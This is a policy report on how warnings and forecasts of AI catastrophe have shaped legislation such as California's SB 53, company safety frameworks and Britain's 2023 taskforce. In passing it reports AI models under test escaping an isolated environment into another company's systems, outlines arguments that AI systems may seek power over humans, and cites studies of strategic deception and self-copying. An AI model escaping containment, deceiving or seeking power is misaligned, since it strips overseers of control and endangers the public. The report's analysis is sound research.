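# How Warnings and Forecasts of AI Catastrophe Have Influenced Boards and Legislatures

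## The warnings, and what it means for them to shape a decision

Warnings of AI catastrophe are public claims that artificial intelligence may escape human control or help people kill on a vast scale. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press overview of the debate. Few people outside a small research community gave the idea much thought until 2023, when well-known researchers and executives signed open letters on the subject. Since then the claims have reached parliaments, ministries, company boards and company filings for investors.

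It is hard to establish what the warnings changed in boards and legislatures. A legislator may quote a warning and then vote for a bill she would have supported anyway. A board may discuss human extinction and still approve the next product at the same meeting. Knowing whether a warning is true helps little, because legislators can pass a law in response to a false warning or ignore a true one. Experts also disagree widely about whether the warnings are true. Veiga found no widely accepted estimate of how soon any of the feared catastrophes might happen and no consensus on how likely they are.

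### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. This definition is hard to apply. The charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), instead ask whether an AI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score it from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems of 2025 fell short on that test because they had wide knowledge but serious gaps in other areas, including long-term memory.

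The definition of AGI has had financial consequences. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were to stop once it reached AGI. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), from the newsletter Tech Trenches, recounts that the two companies rewrote the deal in April 2026 so that payments run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. Four months later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the model GPT-6 Astra and welcomed the "AGI era", which he described as his personal judgement. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test on which Astra had scored 99.9%, replied that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

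Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but a legal definition of it can also cover AGI. In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That includes AI that only matches people, which is AGI. If Brockman is right about Astra, the bill would prohibit a product that OpenAI has already launched.

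A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to do a wide variety of tasks. "Most capable" is a poor basis for a legal duty, so legislators have turned to compute thresholds: quantities of training computation above which a duty applies. In California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, the threshold is 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards it. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A fixed number will drift away from a moving frontier, and for that reason a state department must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. (The wording here follows AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025); AGORA is a database of AI laws.)

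Existential risk covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, but people use the term loosely. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. Loss of control is a related idea. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even if regaining control were impossible, extinction would not always follow.

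Recent statutes define catastrophic risk much more narrowly. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at 100 people, so the figure of 50 is a drafting choice. Because either number is far below the world's population, a legislator can vote for a law on catastrophic risk without holding any view about extinction.

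### Four kinds of claim

Warnings that give a probability of catastrophe get the headlines. CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He offered this as a personal view and later said that the risk from today's models remains low, according to Financial Express in *'AI could kill all humans'*. No single outcome can refute his figure, precise as it looks, because someone who put the chance at 10% would also expect humanity to still be here in 2036. Two such numbers may also refer to different events. The Associated Press noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025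 of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". That outcome is vaguer than extinction and has no deadline.

A forecast of when an AI capability will arrive is not necessarily a warning. The Chinese outlet TMTPost reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026) that in September 2026 an OpenAI executive expected the company to have an internal AGI system before the end of the year. Some readers will take this as a sales pitch and others as grounds for alarm.

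A dated scenario attaches a time to an event. In September 2026, for example, Amodei warned that within six months to a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless companies put more time into safeguards. The condition makes the outcome hard to interpret, even though the deadline is clear. If September 2027 passes without a takeover, Amodei may have been wrong, or the companies may have heeded his warning.

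Some warnings give no date. The best known is the 2023 statement by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. International Business Times quotes it in full in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The statement gives no year or probability, so no event can count as evidence against it. Presumably that helped more than 350 researchers and executives with very different estimates of the risk to sign it. This report counts a claim as a forecast only if it includes a date, a probability or a dated scenario.

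### Who makes the claims, and who disputes them

Researchers who fear loss of control over AI include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind today's systems. Researchers with this fear disagree on the odds. Hinton calls a 10% chance within a decade not unreasonable, but adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects everyone to die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

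Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument for AI catastrophe as a leading one. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. Systems with the goals their makers intended will be much harder to build than misaligned systems that still look attractive enough to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, their power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The argument depends heavily on a thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek it.

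Thorstad grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that AI systems would therefore disempower humanity to get it. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument works only if AI systems are so indifferent to everything else that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity, and he finds no proof of that. He adds that language models understand moral reasons well; when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. This last piece of evidence is weak because it concerns what a model answers in conversation, while the worry is about what a model does when it pursues a task.

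Experimental evidence on this is still limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that a system would need to escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws, not that the event is unlikely. None of the studies gave strong grounds for thinking that its results carry over from the laboratory to real use, and the systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. Three of the paper's six authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, though such a lukewarm verdict does not seem like campaigning.

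Other researchers stress the harm that AI does now or could do without superintelligence, for instance through military drones or cyberattacks on hospitals. They also argue that attention is limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, for example, concentrates on risks at the frontier and leaves out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues explain that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, look at the broader concerns. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, raises a separate objection about method, arguing that nobody can at present confirm or refute the percentages scientifically, according to *Μπορεί η AI να γίνει η αιτία της καταστροφής του ανθρώπινου είδους;*, a summary of a Guardian article by the Greek outlet Newsbeast.

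People who want AI development to speed up, or at least not slow down, give several reasons. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos thinks understanding and controlling AI takes more research. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, says international competition rules out a freeze. President Trump regards the industry as vital to that competition and to the stock market, and has encouraged it to regulate itself.

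The companies belong to more than one of these camps. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have asked for more government oversight while their firms keep releasing more powerful models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, explained this apparent contradiction by saying the company believes that no one else will act responsibly and that it must therefore build the technology itself despite the risk.

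### Attention, framing, decision

Influence comes in three strengths. The weakest is influence on attention, where people with power only discuss the subject. In a legislature, the sign is a hearing or a speech. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". In a boardroom, the sign is an agenda item or a new risk factor in a US securities filing, where the company tells investors what could harm it. Attention can go on for years without consequences. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story run by the Los Angeles Times, reported that Congress had still "done little to rein in the AI industry" in September 2026.

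Influence on framing means that people define the problem in the warning's terms. The findings in a U.S. Senate draft from March 2026 quote both the 2023 letter proposing a six-month pause and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. The operative part of the bill, which reached the Senate as the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction of new AI data centres. Someone could also vote for that because of high electricity bills, without ever having thought about superintelligence. The equivalent in a company is a safety framework, a published policy that ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

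A warning influences a decision when a law or a company's choice differs because of it. This is the strongest kind of influence and the hardest to show. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. According to Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law?*, the law turned voluntary commitments into duties for roughly five to eight companies. Its findings also reflect the warnings' framing, since they include a concern about "loss of control". OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Both are decisions, but whether warnings caused them is a separate question.

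### Rival explanations

A warning influenced a decision only if the decision would have been different without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. This counterfactual problem remains even when a law follows a warning, because progress in AI may have prompted both. Four rival explanations need to be tested against the evidence.

The first alternative explanation is that an incident, rather than a warning, prompted the decision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. Sanders's office cited these events and the companies' own statements to justify the proposed superintelligence ban, MeriTalk reported in *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Ten House members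 from both parties cited escaped agents when they asked for faster votes on AI bills, ExecutiveGov reported in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. If incidents drive legislation, bills should cluster after them and mention them. The July incidents cannot explain SB 53, which became law ten months earlier. Warnings may also affect how legislators respond to incidents. Without years of talk about loss of control, they might have treated the Hugging Face break-in as ordinary hacking.

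Public opinion is another possible explanation. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and politicians could respond to that concern without any warning from experts. If public opinion drives their decisions, we would expect measures to follow what voters want, even where the people issuing warnings want something else. But the warnings may have helped to change voters' views.

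The more suspicious critics see a commercial motive in the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and says they help the leading laboratories recruit, as Gulf News reported in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* makes the opposing point, taken from MIT Technology Review, that telling the public your own product may be catastrophic is an odd way to sell it. For laws, the charge is regulatory capture, meaning that companies bend regulation to serve themselves rather than the public. SB 53 partly fits that charge. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a duty to publish them probably added little to their work. But the revenue threshold spares smaller firms the heaviest duties, and a large company that wanted to burden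 its small rivals would have asked for the opposite. The test of the charge is how closely the final text matches what the companies requested.

Rivalry with China is the standard argument against slowing down, but it can also make legislators want control. The Associated Press reported more urgency in Congress in December 2026 after senators questioned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia amid fears that powerful chips could reach Beijing. If rivalry is driving legislation, much of what passes should concern chips and exports. Rivalry may also explain inaction, since a legislature that does nothing after a warning may have believed it but feared losing the race more.

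The available kinds of evidence differ in how far up the scale from attention to decision they reach.

| Kind of evidence | Level of influence it can detect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | None by itself | Predicts effects but does not observe them |
| Documents and official statements | Attention, framing | Officials may cite a warning to justify a choice they had already made |
| Money and lobbying records | Attention | Show effort and access, not results |
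| Text analysis of hearings and policy papers | Attention, framing | Counts words and cannot see motives |
| Forecast histories | Attention, framing | Citing a forecast is not acting on it |
| Surveys of executives and officials | Attention, framing | People misjudge or misreport what moved them |
| Experiments on legislators and voters | Attention, framing, hypothetical decisions | Isolate a cause, but in an artificial setting |
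| Company filings | Attention, framing | Lawyers add risks out of caution |
| Company decisions | Decision | Safety, cost and reputation often point the same way |
| Statutes | Framing, decision | The text does not reveal what would have passed without the warning |
| Timing of legislative action | Attention, decision | Warnings and incidents often arrive together |

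## Theories of how a warning moves a legislature or a board

Five theories could explain how talk of danger leads to a law or a company decision. Social scientists developed most of them for other subjects, such as the ozone layer or the routines of the US Congress. They are useful to know before reading the evidence because each has implications that can be checked.

### Agenda-setting

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon asked why the US federal government takes up some problems and neglects others. He described three separate "streams", as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*. He rejected the idea of a sequence in which officials notice a problem, civil servants list the solutions and politicians pick the best one.

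In the problem stream, attention moves abruptly from one issue to another, sometimes after a dramatic event. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest groups spend years trimming proposals, which they may have devised for a different problem, until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to voters. In the politics stream, the national mood shifts or an election changes who holds power, which gives politicians a motive to act. Major change requires all three streams to meet during a short "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them. Advocates therefore keep a finished proposal ready and wait for a problem they can attach it to.

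On this theory, a warning about AI can win attention by itself, though probably not for long. It can also prepare people for an incident. Kingdon thought that when the agenda is crowded, even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a problem "already in the back of people's minds". Earlier warnings may have put the problem there before the Hugging Face break-in.

If Kingdon is right, laws passed after an incident should resemble drafts written before it, and interest should fade where nobody has a draft ready. The Senate bill on data centres has attractions unrelated to superintelligence, so it might be a policy that people already wanted and later presented as a response to that risk.

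Kingdon's theory also applies to boards. It draws on the 1972 "garbage can" model of how organisations make choices, in which some people wait for the right moment to present a ready-made project and some managers just want to look decisive. A board might adopt a safety policy after a warning because one of the organisation's departments had already written it.

A weakness of multiple streams theory is that its three streams are easy to find after the fact. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 meaningful applications of the theory between 2000 and 2014. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply it superficially. A major law that passed with no proposal prepared in advance would count against the theory.

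### Epistemic communities

An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opens a journal issue on the idea, describes how such a network gains influence. Officials face a problem they do not understand, and often ask for help only after a crisis disrupts their habits. Experts can cause this disruption themselves by publishing a finding. The experts then explain what causes the problem and what each policy would probably do, which may change what officials believe is in their own interest. Finally, members of the network take posts in agencies and advisory bodies, where their influence can outlast the crisis.

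According to Haas, officials in these conditions want experts to explain a physical or social process and what different actions would lead to, rather than guess the probability of a single event. By that standard, an official can do little with an estimated 10% chance of extinction within a decade, and much more with an explanation of how a model could evade its controls. Haas adds that officials can use probabilities to justify waiting.

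The researchers who warn about AI probably do not form an epistemic community. Many share values and a policy project, but Haas also requires a body of knowledge that the members agree on. He puts networks whose knowledge is disputed in the same category as interest groups and social movements. Researchers who fear loss of control disagree about its probability by a factor of ten, and the instrumental convergence thesis remains contested. Haas notes that politics tends to settle a question when experts split into factions.

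He also offers a way to tell the two kinds of group apart. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would continue. How forecasters behave after a failed forecast is therefore good evidence of which kind of group they belong to.

The theory predicts that officials with no settled views will follow the network most closely, and that countries where it is active will act differently from those where it is not. To show influence, Haas recommends the slow work of identifying the members and their beliefs, tracing whom they advised, and determining which credible alternatives dropped out because of them. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) found that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists.

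Much of the expertise on AI is inside the companies that develop it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant technology firms, which have a stake in the outcome. An official could therefore follow every step Haas describes and end up adopting the industry's view.

### The sociology of expectations

Forecasts can change behaviour long before anyone knows whether they are right. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that many technologies depend on expectations for momentum, especially when they still need investment but nobody has shown that the product is useful. Someone describes a future, and investors, engineers and officials start to plan for it. Their plans put pressure on others to do the same, and this activity makes that future more or less likely.

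The theory covers threats as much as promises. Selin (2006) observes that nanotechnology attracted both from the start, including the fear that it would multiply out of control and cover the world in "grey goo".

The standard example of a forecast that makes itself true is the bank run, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948. Depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. A warning about superintelligence could work in the same way if executives concluded from it that a rival was close to building one, and responded by spending more and testing less. The warning could also make itself false by leading people to take precautions, so a forecast's accuracy is a poor guide to its influence.

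If the theory is right, budgets, contracts and timetables should change after a forecast and before the capability exists. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft is a fair example, because it included terms about an AGI that nobody had built. The theory cannot predict the direction of the change, since the same forecast may lead one board to slow down and another to speed up.

### Securitization

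Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They treat security as a speech act, in which a speaker with some authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valued, such as a state or a people, and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. If the audience accepts this claim, leaders may take measures that would normally break the rules, such as emergency powers, secrecy or bans. If the audience rejects it, the attempt at securitization fails. The analysis does not depend on whether the threat is real.

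The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction looks like an attempt of this kind. If audiences accepted it, we should see exceptional measures. The proposed ban on superintelligence would be one, but a proposal does not show that Congress has accepted the warning. SB 53 fits poorly because its duties to publish and report are ordinary regulation. In a company, an exceptional measure would be a halt that overrides the commercial schedule.

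A rival claim about survival can push a legislature the other way. In September 2026, when asked about human extinction, President Trump said that he had no concerns about it and that his worry was failing to "win AI" while the United States led China, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. A legislature that accepted that claim might well exempt AI companies from ordinary rules on security grounds. The theory explains how either claim could succeed but is little help in predicting which one will.

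### The claim that warnings serve the companies

The remaining theory concerns the speaker's interests. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They chose to ask for more research, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have done something new by exaggerating the future dangers of their own product, which makes its present harms look small and presents the executives as the only people able to control it.

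Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. Some months after that, she pushed to water down much of the Act. The sequence fits his argument, but von der Leyen could instead have believed the warning and separately wanted lighter rules for European business. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that the companies had a secret agreement.

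Other critics list more ways that AI companies could profit from warnings. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), talk of existential risk makes a product sound powerful, attracts investment, and lets companies appear to ask for regulation while "lesser" systems escape it. George Arison, who runs the dating app Grindr, told the BBC that such claims could be a way to justify enormous valuations, though he said Anthropic's staff might believe them. Others in Silicon Valley accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would leave it and OpenAI with a duopoly.

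That last charge is the classic version of regulatory capture, in which established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. The economist George Stigler described it in 1971. Advocates of regulation take the danger seriously. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) concedes that a licensing regime could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that rules based on private expertise may favour industry.

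However, research on capture in AI mostly suggests that it leads to weak rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews conducted in early 2024 with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three mentioned companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful, which is a weaker reason now that investors value Anthropic at $965 billion. The other said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer described a subtler motive: companies want their existing practices written into law so that competitors must pay for them too. This account fits the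 framework duty in SB 53 better than Stigler's does.

A larger study is hard to reconcile with the tobacco comparison. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 articles published around four events, the EU negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The most common patterns included attempts to control the narrative, above all with the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Regulated industries have traditionally made this complaint, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* likens the AI companies' methods to those of tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil firms. Kayser-Bril says the AI companies do the opposite. A company could do both, but if warning of extinction were the industry's most successful strategy, it would probably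 feature more prominently in the study. However, the count reflects only what journalists chose to report.

### Replies to the interest account

One reply is that the warnings are older than the companies. Turing made his prediction in 1951, when there was no AI industry to promote, so executives did not invent the fear. But its age does not explain why governments took it up when they did, which is the subject of Kayser-Bril's argument. He finds no mention of societal collapse among the AI risks listed in US government documents from 2016 or Commission documents from 2021. Companies may have spread an old idea because it had become useful. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 would also explain the timing, even if companies had not promoted the idea.

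Many of the people who give warnings also have nothing to sell. Bengio is an academic, and Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic when he insisted that his posts were "not marketing". I find this reply persuasive about motives, but it doesn't settle who benefits. *Views on AI aren't binary* points out that well-meaning academics and campaigners can promote corporate interests without intending to. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already hold convenient views, without changing anyone's mind. So the speakers' sincerity doesn't explain why some of them got a hearing and others did not.

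People who allege capture have interests too. Jensen Huang, who calls talk of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", sells the chips that AI companies buy. Wei and colleagues note that some corporate accusations seem to serve the accuser. Such interests are a reason to check the charge against the record, but they don't make it false.

The best-supported objection to the idea that the AI industry as a whole wants strict rules to shut out rivals is that companies have fought such rules. Wei and colleagues report that industry resisted the EU AI Act's regulation of general-purpose models and pressed for a broad open-source exemption and for higher compute thresholds that would cover fewer models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation rather than sought new barriers. This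 evidence weighs heavily against the idea, but the companies that fight a bill may not be the ones that gave the warnings, and a company can welcome regulation in public while resisting it in private.

Opposition to bills does not refute the charge of advertising either, because a company can profit from sounding dangerous even if no law ever passes. But the interest account risks explaining everything, since support for a bill can be treated as an attempt to burden rivals and opposition as proof that the warnings were insincere. For the account to be testable, its predictions must be stated in advance. If warnings are advertising, they should cluster around fundraising and product launches. If they are a bid for protection, the companies should request rules that cost smaller rivals more. If they are a way to avoid regulation, the companies should offer voluntary codes whenever binding rules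 are close. None of these versions would easily explain a company that asked for costly rules on itself and still supported them once they were in a bill.

All five theories predict hearings after a famous warning, so we cannot use hearings to tell which theory is right. The table shows where the theories' predictions differ.

| Theory | Who speaks first? | Would the proposed rules bind the speaker? | Does attention fade without an incident? | What kind of measure follows? |
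|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Anyone, but advocates have a proposal ready | No prediction | Yes, and quickly | An older proposal, trimmed to be acceptable |
| Epistemic communities | Experts, often once officials ask for help | Yes, if the experts' causal beliefs require it | Less, once experts hold official posts | Similar policies wherever the network is active |
| Sociology of expectations | People whose plans depend on the forecast | No prediction | Not while people still plan around the forecast | New budgets and timetables, often before any law |
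| Securitization | Someone with authority to speak about survival | Yes, with few exemptions | Not if the audience has accepted the threat | Bans, pauses or emergency powers |
| Interest | Companies, or people whose views suit them | Lightly, or less than it binds rivals | It follows fundraising, launches and pending bills | Voluntary codes, or rules that match the companies' existing practice |

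## The documentary record: from research circles to heads of government

All five theories require someone to bring a warning to decision-makers. In 2023 much of this happened in public or left documents, so researchers can follow it by process tracing. They reconstruct a decision step by step from records and participants' accounts, and ask at each step what evidence they would expect if a given explanation were true. To show that a prime minister acted on a warning, for example, they must show that he heard it, but this is weak evidence because he could have acted for other reasons. A politician repeating a campaign group's sentence word for word is stronger evidence because it is hard to explain away.

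Process tracing can establish who had access to whom, whose wording officials borrowed and whom governments appointed, but not what the same governments would have done without the warnings. ChatGPT had been released to the public only months earlier, and ministers would have had to say something about AI anyway.

### The research circle before 2023

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that a machine much cleverer than people might resist any attempt to change its goals, so its makers could have only one chance to choose them well. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico, and thousands of people signed its open letter on research to keep AI beneficial. The institute held a second conference in 2017 at Asilomar in California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for AI development.

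Some company founders shared these fears early on. In 2011, Shane Legg, who had co-founded the laboratory DeepMind the year before, called AI the "number one risk for this century". Governments took much less interest. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, said in 2023 that such ideas had until recently been "on the fringes of credible discussion".

### Two appeals in the spring of 2023

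The connection between this circle and the pause letter of March 2023 is easy to document. The Future of Life Institute organised the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which quotes an Asilomar principle in its opening lines and cites Bostrom's book and Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking in its notes. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days before the letter's date. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause of at least six months, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and the signatories replied that this point was "now".

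The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic content, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. These requests are easier to compare with later policy than the pause, which no major laboratory adopted. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2024) concluded in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the letter had drawn headlines but done nothing to slow AI's momentum.

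Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 initial signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The total eventually passed 31,000. Some early signatures turned out to be fake, and some researchers cited in the letter's notes disagreed with it. The notes cite a paper co-written by Timnit Gebru, but the institute she founded responded that existentially dangerous AI was "hype" that companies used to attract attention and capital. A citation can therefore identify a campaign's sources without showing that the people cited support it.

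The extinction statement followed on 30 May. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton and Bengio, AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but no leader of Meta did. None of those three heads had signed the pause letter, and they probably found this statement more acceptable because it contained no specific demands on their companies.

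The organisers aimed only to draw attention to the most severe risks. They explained in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concerns about these risks, and said they hoped to "open up discussion". In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked for much more, including guardrails, new institutions and an international effort on the scale of the one against nuclear war. The signatories had not endorsed those requests.

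The statement is useful for process tracing because it is a single distinctive sentence. Von der Leyen (2023) read it out in full in her annual address to the European Parliament that September, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak (2023), did the same six weeks later in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. This is about the strongest evidence of borrowing possible, but it doesn't establish influence on a decision. Von der Leyen then defended the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement. Both leaders also proposed an AI body inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. Sunak may have taken the idea from her, or both may have heard it from someone else.

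### The British path

Britain's ministers did not seem worried about existential risk from AI in March 2023. Their white paper on AI regulation mentioned it only briefly, as a high-impact but low-probability risk.

In April Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, published the essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the Financial Times. He wrote that he had asked an AI researcher at a London dinner in February how far away AGI was, and the researcher had said it was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth warned that such a system could make the human race obsolete or destroy it, and he disclosed that he had signed the pause letter. He wanted legislators to question AI executives under oath about their timelines. He also imagined a regime called "the Island", which would allow researchers to try to build godlike AI inside one highly secure facility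 and outlaw attempts anywhere else. He doubted that governments would recognize the danger without a catastrophe.

On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. It had announced the taskforce the month before. According to *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement, so that Britain would have its own capabilities and use AI widely. Safety was part of the plan, largely as a way to earn the trust that adoption required. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, was to advise ministers until they found someone to lead the taskforce. TIME describes him as on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI firms and quotes him as saying that governments had protocols for talking to one another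 but none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic, a gap he hoped to fill.

The best record of direct contact dates from 24 May, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), their joint statement published by the UK government, lists the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Two people with knowledge of a meeting between Sunak and three AI chief executives later recalled that he had asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If they meant this meeting, the dates conflict, because the extinction statement came out six days later. Sunak may have seen it in advance, since the organisers must have collected signatures before publication, or the two people may have merged two conversations. Their account supports the claim that the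 statement got his attention, but it is unreliable evidence of when.

On 18 June the government appointed Hogarth to chair the taskforce, and he agreed to sell his holdings in companies building foundation models. He would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce would now make safety research a key focus ahead of an international summit. Hogarth cited the extinction statement when he invited AI specialists to join him. By September the organisation had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, Bengio was advising it, and the Center for AI Safety was one of its new partners.

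This is the strongest evidence in the British record that warnings influenced a decision. Ministers had committed the £100 million before the extinction statement, but the purpose of the money changed under Hogarth, a chairman who had signed the pause letter. This fits Kingdon's theory well, because an existing policy became the answer to a problem that had just gained attention. Still, the government did not mention Hogarth's essay when it appointed him. It cited his business experience and annual report on the state of AI, and might have chosen him for those alone.

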